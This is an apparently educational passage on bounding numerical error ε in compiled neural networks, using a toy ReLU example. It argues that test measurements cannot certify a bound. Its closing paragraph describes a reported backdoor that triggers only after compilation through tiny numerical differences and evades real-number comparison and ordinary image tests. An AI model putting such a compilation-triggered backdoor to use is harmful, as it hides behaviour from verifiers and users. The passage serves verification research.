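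A short calculation gives a limit that holds for every input. The changed weight multiplies x1, which is at most 1, so h2 changes by at most 0.04. ReLU never makes a difference larger, and W2 multiplies the result by 1. Therefore ε is 0.04, and the compiled output is at most 1.04. This limit is higher than necessary, because the compiled network is the max network, whose output never exceeds 1.

Measurements, such as the 0.80% difference in the AutoParallel experiment, cannot replace such a calculation. A test can show that a proposed ε is too small, as the input (1, 1) does, but it cannot show that ε is large enough.

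The distinction matters most if the developer may be dishonest. Chen and colleagues built models with a backdoor that works only after compilation. The backdoor relies on tiny numerical differences rather than an incorrect rewrite, so a comparison over real numbers would probably find nothing wrong. Tests on ordinary images would probably miss it too. But a valid ε would have to cover the images that trigger the backdoor, where the output changes completely, so it would be too large to prove any useful safety property for the compiled model.
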